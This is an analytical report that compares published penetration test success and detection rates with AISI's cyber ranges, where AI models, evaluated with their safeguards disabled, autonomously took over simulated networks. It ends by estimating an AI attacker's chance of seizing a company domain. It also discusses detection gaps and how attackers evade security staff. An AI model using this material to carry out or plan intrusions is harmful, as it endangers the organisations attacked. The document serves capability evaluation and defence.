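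The attacks as a whole didn't get shorter. The median time from the start of an attack to data theft was 73 hours in the 2025 report and 79 hours in the 2026 report, though the two figures may not cover quite the same kinds of attack. If most of these intruders took over the domain between their first attempt and the theft, they needed between a few hours and just over three days of clock time. A tester who starts on Monday morning and takes three working days finishes after 56 clock hours, and one who takes five finishes after 104. Criminals would then be about as fast as human testers or faster, but the gap would be much smaller than a comparison of 3.4 hours with five days suggests.

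Another published time is shorter still and covers even less of the attack. *The New SLA* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the security firm CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes from a criminal's first access to the first move to another machine. At the furniture maker, that could be the move from the clerk's laptop to an old print server. Anderson calls this a 65% increase in speed over the year before, which means the time fell from about 48 minutes to 29, or by 40%. Sophos uses the percentage differently, and its 70% increase in speed means that the time itself fell by 70%.

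### Why criminals may be faster or slower than testers

Compromised identities, such as stolen or guessed passwords, were the root cause of 67% of the cases in Sophos' latest report. The intruders in those cases started roughly where an assumed-breach test does, with a working login.

Criminals also don't have to worry about breaking things. Positive Technologies found weaknesses in protocols such as those for name lookups at 94% of the companies whose network traffic it analysed in 2019, but its testers rarely attacked them because that can disrupt the client's operations. Criminals can start with these weaknesses. They also don't need to write a report, although skipping it shortens the whole job more than the time to domain administrator.

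More than a third of the attacks whose start Sophos could time began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. in the victim's local time. An intruder who breaks in at midnight can work for nine hours before the company's IT staff arrive, while an equally skilled tester working office hours would not reach nine hours until the second day.

Other intruders have reasons to go slowly. Someone who wants to read a company's email for a year gains little by taking over the domain on the first day and risks attracting attention. Mandiant (2026) reports that the median time from break-in to detection rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long espionage operations and North Koreans who got jobs as IT workers. This shows that a good number of intruders can take their time, though it doesn't measure how long they take to reach domain administrator.

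Some intruders break into a network and then have to wait for a buyer, who carries out the attack. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counted 221 offers of access on one criminal forum and 208 on another within six months. Sellers commonly offered domain-level privileges, which give the buyer full or nearly full control from the start. That might explain a few cases in Shier's data in which someone had entered the Active Directory servers before the recorded start of the attack.

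For at least some groups, the wait between break-in and hand-off is disappearing. Mandiant finds that attackers who break in increasingly work directly with the groups that take over, instead of advertising the access. The hand-off takes 22 seconds, according to the headline of Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. At that speed, the second group must have agreed to the deal before the break-in and probably receives the access automatically.

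## How do the conditions of a test differ from those of a real attack?

An internal penetration test is easier than a real attack mainly because the client gives the testers their foothold and usually lets them carry on if its security staff notice them. It is also harder in some ways, because the testers have only a week or two and mustn't damage anything. The published success rates probably overstate a real intruder's chances at a company whose staff respond quickly to an intrusion, but they may understate what a patient intruder could do once inside a company where nobody acts on alerts.

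### Getting in from outside

Rapid7's testers got from the internet into the internal network in about 20% of the external tests in Rapid7's 2019 report. Positive Technologies' testers did so in 96% of their external tests in 2023 (apparently 26 of 27, judging by the company's other percentages for those tests). The difference in year accounts for little of the gap, since Positive Technologies' testers had already succeeded in 93% of 28 external tests in 2019, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can penetrate local networks in just 30 minutes*.

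Besides cloud hosting and differences in scope, the clients' software may explain part of the gap. In about 25 external tests in 2021–22, Positive Technologies got into ten organisations through flaws in Bitrix, a Russian system for managing websites. Without those flaws, the success rate would still have been about 56% even if the testers had found no other way into those ten, so Bitrix alone can't explain the difference.

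Time may explain some of it. Positive Technologies needed an average of ten days to get in during 2023, about as long as Rapid7's average contract lasted in 2019. But in its tests from mid-2020 to mid-2021, Positive Technologies needed only two days on average, as MSSP Alert reports, and still got into 93% of organisations.

An outside attacker must first get into the internal network, so the success rate of internal tests can overstate a company's risk from outsiders. In Rapid7's 2019 report, 20% of external tests reached the internal network and 76% of internal tests reached domain administrator. Multiplying the two gives a 15% chance of getting from the internet to domain administrator, a fifth of the internal rate. The same calculation with Positive Technologies' figures for 2023 gives 96%. It assumes that the networks testers can enter from outside are as hard to take over as the others,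 which may not be true.

Rapid7's 20% is probably too low for a determined criminal, who can combine methods that clients often buy as separate tests. Rapid7 counts phishing as a separate kind of engagement, and Positive Technologies left phishing and attacks on wireless networks out of its 2021–22 figures. Real intruders also come in through other companies. In the incidents Positive Technologies investigated from late 2024 to late 2025, 36% began with a web application and 28% with a trusted partner, such as a supplier with access to the victim's network. The furniture maker can't give testers permission to attack its IT supplier, so an ordinary test leaves that route out.

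A criminal who wants money also doesn't need to get into any particular company. If the chance of getting into each one is 20%, an attacker who tries ten has an 89% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Real attackers do gain footholds like the ones clients give testers. Positive Technologies found signs of earlier intrusions by real attackers in 21% of its projects in 2023, compared with 7% of organisations in 2021–22. The samples are small, and the signs don't show how far the intruders got.

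### Defenders who let the testers carry on

Many tests involve no real defence. In Rapid7's 2019 report, detection and response played a part in only 52% of the engagements in which testers compromised a network. A client that knows it can't yet detect intruders has little reason to pay for proof of it, and would rather the testers spent their time looking for weaknesses.

According to Rapid7's 2020 report, internal testers usually continue after the client's staff notice them, so detection usually isn't an obstacle. Clients may also make exceptions for the testers' software.

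Suppose the furniture maker's security software blocks the tester's program on Monday morning, and the IT department adds an exception so that she can use the rest of the week for testing. On Thursday she becomes domain administrator, and her firm records a success, although a criminal would have needed another way past the software.

Staff who know about a test may also behave differently. They may dismiss a genuine warning because they assume the testers caused it, or watch the screens more closely than usual. Some tests avoid this by giving no notice. Positive Technologies points out that an internal test can serve as an unannounced drill. CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessments start with a long, unannounced simulation of an attack by a foreign state, and the testers work with the defenders only afterwards.

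### What the detection figures measure

Say the tester uses the clerk's login on the old print server. The server records the login, and monitoring software may check that record against its rules and raise an alert, because the clerk has never used that server before. Someone in IT may then read the alert, recognise an attack and disconnect the tester's machine.

Reports often use "detection" to cover log entries, alerts and interventions alike, but log entries and alerts don't slow the tester down. Her chance of becoming domain administrator falls only if a person or software intervenes. Even when security software automatically blocks one action, she can still try another.

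Picus measures logging, alerts and blocking in its attack simulations. Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* covers the 2025 results, and *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (Mitchell, 2026) covers the 2026 results. Rapid7 instead asks its testers whether anyone noticed them. SecurityWeek's *Two-thirds of Enterprises Usually Breached by White Hat Hackers* (2017) covers Rapid7's earliest results, and MSSP Alert covers those from the 2018 report.

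| Source | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Picus, 2025 | Logged 54%, raised an alert 14% | Simulated attacks |
| Picus, 2026 | Logged 58%, raised an alert 14% | Simulated attacks |
| Picus, 2026 | Blocked 37% | Simulated actions after the attacker has a working login |
| Rapid7, late 2016 | Testers unnoticed: over two-thirds | 128 tests, mostly external |
| Rapid7, 2017–18 | Testers unnoticed: 61% | Engagements of all kinds |
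| Rapid7, 2018–19 | Testers noticed before reaching the internal network 20%, afterwards 53% | Engagements in which detection played a part |

Neither firm's published figures include the share of attacks that a company's staff stopped, which would be the best indicator of a real intruder's chances.

Picus's customers logged slightly more in 2026 than in 2025 but got no more alerts. This may be partly because performance problems accounted for 49% of the faults Picus found in detection rules, about twice the previous year's share. Defences blocked 79% of attempts to gain higher privileges, but only about 10% of the quiet actions intruders use to explore a network and collect data.

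The 14% applies to single actions, and an intrusion consists of many, so the share of real intrusions that raise no alert may be lower than 86%. If an attacker took ten actions and each had an independent 14% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or 78%. The true figure is probably lower, since none of the ten would raise an alert on a machine that doesn't send its records to the monitoring system.

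If defences blocked each action with a probability of 37%, an attacker would get through six actions without a block only 6% of the time. But a block ends an attack only if the attacker has no other method or machine to try, or if someone follows up on the block.

Clients rarely noticed Positive Technologies' testers in 2019, when 47% of the testers' actions looked like ordinary work. In an attack of six actions, the chance that all six look ordinary is about 1% if they are independent, so nearly every such attack includes something unusual that defenders could detect. Positive Technologies, which sells monitoring systems, says that these systems can also detect the ordinary-looking actions.

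About two-thirds of Rapid7's testers went unnoticed, but that figure includes tests of clients who weren't looking for them. In the tests from late 2016, 14% of the sites had no detection controls. According to a footnote in the 2019 report, this somewhat inflated the earlier figures, and the comparable rate for 2018–19 was around 65%. The footnote calls this a "detection rate", but it must be the share of testers who went unnoticed, since it is close to the earlier 61% and detection played a part in only about half of the tests.

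Testers went unnoticed in 65% of engagements and were noticed in the other 35%. Those 35% presumably all came from the 52% of engagements in which detection played a part, so clients who were watching noticed the testers about 67% of the time (35 / 52).

Even when defenders notice a tester, they may do so too late. Most detections in 2018–19 happened after the tester had reached the internal network, and some may have happened after the tester had become domain administrator. Once they have reached their goal, testers also have less reason than criminals to hide what they did, because they need the records for their report.

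### CISA's comparison of two security teams

In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an advisory about red team exercises it ran at the same time at a water utility and an organisation that provided government services. A SOC (security operations centre) is the team that watches for attacks. The testers used nearly identical methods against both organisations, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

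At the government organisation, the testers found a web application that still had its default password. They used it to send phishing emails from an address the staff trusted, which gave them access to four workstations. They then exploited a badly configured certificate template to act as an administrator, and reached every sensitive system they had targeted. The healthcare organisation's domain was compromised through the same kind of flaw.

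*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) explains why nobody stopped the testers. The monitoring systems raised alerts, but the staff were also receiving thousands of false ones, many rated as more serious. They looked at some of the real alerts, couldn't establish who owned the system involved or what it did, and marked them as false. The organisation had several security teams with different monitoring tools. No team could see what the others saw, and there was no written procedure for passing a problem on. The testers read the security staff's email and found that nobody had noticed them.

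eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) also reports that the water utility's staff spotted the first attempts to break in and isolated the affected machines within minutes. They investigated with the engineers and reinstalled the machines before returning them to their users. CISA's testers could continue only from a foothold that the utility granted them, which is called an assumed breach. From there they found a file with a readable password for a service account that had extensive rights over a domain controller, and they took over the domain. The staff later quarantined a machine that the testers had reached on the way to the network that controls industrial equipment.

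CISA's testers would count as succeeding in two out of two tests in a table of success rates. But a criminal using the same methods would have taken over only the government organisation, at least on that attempt, because the water utility would not have given them a new foothold. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026) describes the utility as having passed. That is fair for the break-in, but the utility still lost its domain once the testers were inside. Its staff would also have to catch every later attempt, and two organisations are far too few to show how often staff manage that.

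### What testers can't do

Testers run out of time. In Rapid7's tests from late 2016, 89% lasted less than two weeks, and an intruder has no such deadline.

An intruder who stays longer is more likely to be present when an administrator logs in, even if the intruder only waits. Suppose the furniture maker's IT manager uses a domain administrator account on the old print server once every four weeks, to install updates, and the login stays in the server's memory only until the server restarts that evening. Testers who control the server for one week have about a one-in-four chance of being there on that day, while an intruder who controls it for four weeks is certain to be.

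An intruder who waits gives the defenders more time, but perhaps isn't much more likely to be found. In the 2018 report, Rapid7 found that a tester who wasn't noticed within a day was unlikely to be noticed at all. That finding covers only short tests, though, not intrusions that last several months.

Besides avoiding disruption, testers follow other rules that don't bind criminals. PTES's *Post Exploitation*, part of a widely known standard for penetration tests, bars testers from using third-party services to crack passwords and from sharing other client data with outsiders without the client's consent. A tester who has captured the clerk's hash may therefore have to crack it on her own firm's computers within the week, while a criminal can rent as much computing power as he can pay for.

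Some restrictions have little effect on how often testers reach domain administrator, because they mainly limit what testers do afterwards. Positive Technologies' testers stopped one step short of causing serious harm in 2020–21. In 2021–22 they copied account data that would have let them forge logins with any privileges, but the rules agreed with clients prevented them from doing so. The testers already controlled the domain when these limits applied, but the limits make tests a poor guide to how much damage an attacker would do.

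Removing the limits on testers' time and methods could raise Rapid7's 76% success rate by at most 24 percentage points for an intruder who is already inside the network. The published figures can't show how much a quick response from defenders would lower the rate, because most internal tests continue after defenders respond.

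## How hard are purpose-built cyber ranges by the same measures?

The main ranges for AI attackers include The Last Ones and Zero Energy, both from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). An expert needs about as long to complete The Last Ones as to take over many real company networks, but its builders planted an attack path and left out most defences. Zero Energy has no planted path and is better protected than many companies that human testers have taken over, although it is small and nobody responds to attacks on it. AI models have completed both ranges without human help.

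### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a company network of around 20 computers, divided into four separate parts, according to The Decoder. The AI model starts with a connection to the network but no login. Positive Technologies' testers started from the same position in 2021–22 and 2023.

A network of twenty computers is small. The furniture maker's has 340, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a university network of 8,000 on which an AI system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human testers. An attacker has less to search on a small network, but also fewer forgotten servers and reused passwords to find.

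AISI describes the attack as ending in full network takeover, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the objective more exactly as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database. A model that took over the domain but never reached the database wouldn't complete the range, whereas Positive Technologies would count that test as a success. The attack also requires some reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), which the common attacks on Active Directory don't.

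AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14. It is unclear why the figure rose. At eight hours a day, the current estimate is two and a half working days and the earlier one a little under two. Internal tests by Positive Technologies in 2023 took a similar time, with all but the fastest lasting one to seven days.

The match may be less close than it looks, because the real times include days spent on servers that turned out to be useless, and an estimate may not allow enough time for that. AISI timed experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It warns that these estimates could be too high or too low.

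The 32 steps in The Last Ones, grouped into nine stages, aren't comparable with the nine or eleven in Positive Technologies' averages, because AISI and Positive Technologies count different things. Within AISI's ranges, the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers The Last Ones and a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts but never completed Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. A later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

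Neither range has active defenders or the usual security software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. Human testers often have some of the same freedom, but their clients usually have security software.

AISI stops each attempt once a model has read and written a total of 100 million tokens (short pieces of words), much as a contract limits a tester's time. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the model didn't finish within that limit, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it got there. In the paper on the two ranges, each tenfold increase in the computing power that models used brought roughly the same gain in performance.

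### What a planted path changes

A range with a planted path is solvable by design. If AISI rebuilt the furniture maker's network as a range, it would put in the clerk's weak password, the old print server and the administrator's leftover login, and check that an attacker could get from each to the next. AISI would then know that a model that got stuck had missed something, whereas a tester who gets stuck on the real network can't tell whether she has missed something or there is no path to find.

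Most real networks seem to have a path to full control. Rapid7's testers took full control in two-thirds to three-quarters of their internal tests, and in most years Positive Technologies' testers did so in every test the firm counted. At the median company in Positive Technologies' tests of 2021–22, the shortest path had two steps. Nobody designed these paths to be long, but range builders who want to measure progress over 32 steps have to close any shortcut that would let an attacker skip ten of them. Even allowing for different ways of counting steps, a range may take more work than many real networks.

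But a real network is harder to search. It may have thousands of accounts and permissions that lead nowhere, and a model that does well on 20 machines could use up its budget exploring 2,000.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate network, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs automatically.

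These measures would stop many of the attacks that human testers rely on. Signing makes it much harder to relay a captured login. The dedicated workstation keeps administrators' logins off ordinary machines, where an intruder could extract them. An attacker who took over the corporate domain wouldn't automatically control the research domain, which belongs to another forest. When Rapid7 tested a utility or energy company with smart cards and long passwords, its tester succeeded only because one Windows server accepted unsigned connections, so he might well have failed on Zero Energy.

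To complete the range, a model had to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in Administrator account. This amounts to becoming domain administrator, because Windows accepts the hash in place of the password.

AISI planted no path to that account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it might not have known whether the network was secure or the model was too weak an attacker.

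AISI gave the models only the objective. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this kind of research in its earlier ranges, and human testers seldom attempt it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These are clock hours, since the software runs overnight. At their median times, if both models started at nine on Monday morning, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish soon after midnight and GPT-6 Astra before four on Wednesday morning. A human tester who needed three working days would finish at five on Wednesday afternoon, but the human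 times come from other networks, many of them less well protected.

Some coverage compared the fastest run with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it. A human team's time on the same range would be a more useful comparison.

### The setup error and the missing protections

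AISI had meant the models to start outside the simulated company and break into some external machines first. A mistake in the router's settings let them send traffic that appeared to come from inside, so they could reach the protected services and the domain controllers directly, although they still had no login.

The mistake has little effect on a comparison with internal penetration tests, because a tester who plugs a device into the furniture maker's network starts in much the same position, able to reach the servers but without an account. But the mistake means the results provide no evidence about breaking in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of the range.

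Two other departures from a fully protected network probably mattered more. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored logins so that even someone with administrator rights on a machine can't easily extract them. The systems also had only the updates available before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Many real companies are two months behind on updates, but a company with every update installed and Credential Guard on would have been a harder target.

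In other respects the range was harder than an ordinary company. It had no real users, so an attacker could not trick a clerk or wait for an IT employee to log in to a compromised machine. It also had none of the old systems that tend to accumulate in a real business, and human testers depend heavily on both these systems and users' mistakes.

The effect of leaving out cloud services is less clear. AISI says that entirely on-premises networks are unusual today. A cloud login system might give an attacker another way in, or it might protect some of the company's data after the attacker takes control of the domain.

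AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit how much the public versions of the models help with hacking, so ordinary customers might not be able to get the same results. This does not change how hard the network is to attack.

### Results that later models have overtaken

Results on these ranges went out of date quickly during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model included in the table, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones but never finished the attack.

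| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

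The smaller differences mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten for GPT-5.5, and AISI later reported three. Even Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could easily be chance, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about one time in four. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy is much harder to attribute to chance, though AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

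In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) calculated in April that a human expert would complete The Last Ones more cheaply, faster and more reliably than Mythos Preview. An attacker who succeeds three times in ten pays for an average of 3.3 attempts per takeover, so low reliability raises the cost. By December, the cost argument no longer held for the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved a harder range every time for a median of $168. A tester charging $100 an hour would have to finish in about 1 hour and 40 minutes to match that.

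The newer model's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed for each attempt at the easier range.

*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested AI systems on an open set of ranges and concluded that they were far from reliable at carrying out a whole attack. Their results varied a lot between runs, and they struggled with long sequences of actions after breaking in. The Astra models had neither problem on Zero Energy. The paper also found that AI systems left warning signs when defences were active. Zero Energy can't show whether newer models leave fewer, because nobody was monitoring it.

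### Attacks on real products

In September 2026, Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra partly on real products instead of simulated companies. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so even specialists can misjudge how difficult a challenge will be for a model. The same caution applies to AISI's view that its Zero Energy range is much harder than The Last Ones, a difference AISI can't quantify.

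One of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra discovered was in a widely used open-source database system, and it let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. The latest release at the time also had the flaw, so if the furniture maker kept its order book in that database, installing every update would not have removed it. A network with no planted path and no known weaknesses may therefore still be open to an attacker who can find new weaknesses.

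Irregular's smaller simulations of network attacks have become too easy to distinguish the best models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

Their scores for evading security measures were almost identical, at 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra still got through Zero Energy with automatic security software running. Apparently, an attacker can fail at evasion fairly often and still succeed if nobody follows up.

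Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI's later result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Zero Energy lacked some protections. An attacker on a network can also choose among many targets, whereas each of Irregular's challenges set a specific objective.

### When a defender acts

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) measured how much a defender changes the result. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI attacker on several ranges, first alone and then against an AI defender that could fix weaknesses, watch for intrusions and respond to them. Success meant capturing flags (pieces of data hidden on the target machines) in some ranges and taking full control of machines in others.

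| Scenario | Attacker alone | With the AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Network of 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Network of 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines | No machines |
| Enterprise exercise | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 of 13 machines |

The first two rows show the most effective of three ways to deploy the defender. The paper reports that the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%, which gives the "about 6". The defender also slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed in that exercise.

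Part of the improvement came from repairing the network rather than catching the intruder. On the first two networks, sessions lasted 60 minutes. The main defender, running on Claude Opus 4.6, finished its initial repairs in 4 to 15 minutes, so the attacker faced a better-protected network for most of the hour. With several days, the attacker might have found another way in.

In one of the arrangements, the defender had full rights on every machine and could change them all at once, which a human IT team could hardly do. If the furniture maker's IT staff replaced every service password on a Monday morning, they might stop the payroll and the order system. A range has no business operations to disrupt, so the zeros are probably too optimistic for most companies.

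A quick defender can also fail. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried a smaller model, alias2-mini, which detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 in the enterprise exercise and removed malware that Opus 4.6 left in place. But it never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defenders to keep pace with attackers, because better models help both. Several of them work for the company behind alias2-mini and others for the firm that supplied the professional ranges, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. A company also benefits from better models only if it installs a defender built on them and trusts it to change live systems. The Astra results don't show whether defenders will keep pace, because Zero Energy had no defender of this kind.

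Another weakness of ranges is that agents can retrieve published solutions, called write-ups, as some did in the experiments. AISI prevented this on Zero Energy by cutting off internet access.

### Ranges beside real tests

Together, the two Astra models completed Zero Energy in all 23 of their finished runs. Positive Technologies' testers also succeeded in all 23 of their internal tests in 2019, but each of those tests was on a different network. The models' record is therefore good evidence that they can reliably take over Zero Energy, and much weaker evidence of how they would do on other networks.

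Unlike the ranges, CISA's two red team exercises gave real staff a chance to stop the testers. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the testers reached domain-level control at both organisations, although one security team had contained the first break-in.

The Last Ones resembles one of the weaker companies in the published tests, both in its defences and in the expert time it needs. Zero Energy is more like a small company with unusually careful administrators and nobody on duty to respond to alarms. In the table, a dash means no comparable figure is available.

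| Test | Starting position | Computers | Steps | Time | Planted path | Active defenders | Finishing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Network connection, no login | About 20 | 32 | 20 expert hours, estimated | Yes | None | Data from a protected database |
| Zero Energy | Network connection, no login; internal servers reachable by mistake | Fewer than at most companies | No set path | 15.4 hours, median for GPT-6.2 Astra | No | None, only automatic security software | Administrator of the research domain |
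| Enterprise exercise, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | An entry point chosen by the experimenters | 13 | – | – | – | An AI defender in some runs | Full control of individual machines |
| Positive Technologies, 2021–22 | Network connection | – | 2 in the median shortest path | 5 days on average | No | – | Domain administrator |
| Rapid7, 2018–19 | Usually a laptop on the network | – | – | Contracts of about 80 hours | No | In about half of successful engagements | Sensitive data or domain administrator |
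| CISA, healthcare organisation, 2023 | Network connection, no login | – | 6 in one of four paths | Within a week | No | – | Domain administrator |
| CISA, water utility, 2026 | Foothold granted by the client | – | – | – | No | Staff who isolated machines | Control of the domain |

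## What do the figures imply for an automated attacker on a real network?

By a rough calculation, an AI attacker that already has a foothold has between a 10% and 90% chance of taking over a company's domain. More than half of this spread comes from uncertainty about how reliably the attacker can complete an attack on an unfamiliar network, and about a quarter from uncertainty about whether anyone will stop it. The chance is probably above 50% if the attacker uses the best models of late 2026 with their safeguards off and nobody responds to alarms. AI agents have already broken into real companies, but nobody seems to have published how often they then become domain administrator.

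### Why a real network could be easier than a range

Human testers take over most of the networks that clients let them attack, often in one or two steps. An AI model that can complete a cyber range built to be long and difficult should therefore be able to take over an ordinary company's network.

A company also tends to have several paths, while a range may have only one. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts. If a model had the same chance on each of three separate paths at the furniture maker, the chance that at least one would work would be 66% (1 − 0.7³). With five paths, it would be 83%.

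Those percentages are too high if the model keeps failing for the same reason. For example, a model that can't crack the company's passwords will fail on every path that needs a cracked password. But it can still succeed through a single path that avoids cracking. CISA's testers found four ways to take over the healthcare organisation's domain, and the one through the printer and the certificate template involved no password cracking.

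Tests by human testers are better evidence that paths to domain administrator exist than that an intruder would complete one. Testers spend most of their time looking for a path, and an AI attacker would have to search too. Many clients also let testers continue after noticing them, whereas a company that noticed a real intruder would try to stop the attack.

### Why it could be harder

Real networks are larger than ranges and contain many accounts and machines that don't help an attacker reach domain administrator. Mistakes are also riskier because they can alert defenders. A wrong password guess on a range without defenders wastes only a few tokens, but at the furniture maker, a handful of wrong guesses locks the clerk out of her account, she calls the IT department, and someone checks the log.

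The strongest part of this case is that neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has a defender who could stop an attack. Staff at the water utility in CISA's exercise isolated the first compromised machines within minutes, and an AI defender stopped the attacker completely in three of the four scenarios that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested.

The low success rates of automated testing tools are much weaker evidence, because they depend on who the customers are and how often they test. The older tools are also a poor guide to what an AI model could achieve if it can write new tools when the old ones fail.

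### ARTEMIS on a network of 8,000 machines

A network's size alone may not be much of an obstacle to an automated attacker, judging by an experiment described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten security professionals and several AI agents attacked the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, and each participant received an account with a student's permissions.

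The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours. They ran their own system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but scored only the first ten. In ARTEMIS, one AI model plans the work and assigns tasks to others, up to eight of which ran at once. A separate part checks each finding before submitting it.

Participants earned more points for vulnerabilities that were more serious or harder to find and exploit. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, behind a professional. Nine of the eleven vulnerabilities it submitted were valid. The other version, which ran on GPT-5, outscored half of the professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

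The better version did especially well on seriousness, where only one professional scored higher. It scored 41 for technical difficulty, well below the winner's 67, but this would not matter to an intruder, because a simple attack that gives administrator rights is as useful as a difficult one.

The professionals' results also suggest that a large network can help an attacker. Together the ten testers found 49 different vulnerabilities, but most were each found by only one or two people. All ten found at least one that gave system or administrator access. Each tester could search a small part of the network, miss nearly everything the others found, and still find something serious.

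The study did not measure full domain control. The university had few Windows machines and managed its logins through a Linux-based system, so administrator access to one machine there isn't the same as controlling a company's domain. The study also didn't test how well ARTEMIS could avoid being stopped by defenders. The IT department knew about the experiment, and one of its staff monitored the network to prevent accidents. A researcher also watched the agents and could end a session at any time.

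ARTEMIS was wrong more often than the professionals. Two of the eleven findings from its better version were invalid, as were five of the eleven from the other version. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. In a penetration test, an invalid finding wastes some of the client's time, but an intruder who wrongly believes a login works may try it on several machines and set off an alert.

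The study also gives a reason to be careful with results from artificial tests. On Cybench, a set of separate hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside a simpler system called CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53 points with ARTEMIS and 19 with CyAgent. The exercises gave almost no sign of this nearly threefold gap. Ranges are closer to real networks, but their results could mislead in the same way.

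All of these results came from 2025 models, which were far weaker than the Astra models. They found serious flaws among 8,000 machines in ten hours, so the size of a company network with 340 machines is unlikely, by itself, to stop a model from late 2026.

### A rough calculation

An attacker with a foothold takes over the domain if the network has a usable path, the attacker completes it and nobody stops the attack. This gives a simple model:

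chance of success = share of networks with a usable path × chance that the attacker completes it × chance that nobody stops it

| Factor | Low case | High case | Where the values come from | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A usable path exists | 0.67 | 1.0 | Success rates of Rapid7's testers in 2017–18 and of Positive Technologies' testers | 18% |
| The attacker completes it | 0.3 | 1.0 | Claude Mythos Preview, first version, on The Last Ones; GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 55% |
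| Nobody stops the attack | 0.5 | 0.9 | Assumed | 27% |
| Chance of success | 0.10 | 0.90 | Product of the three | 100% |

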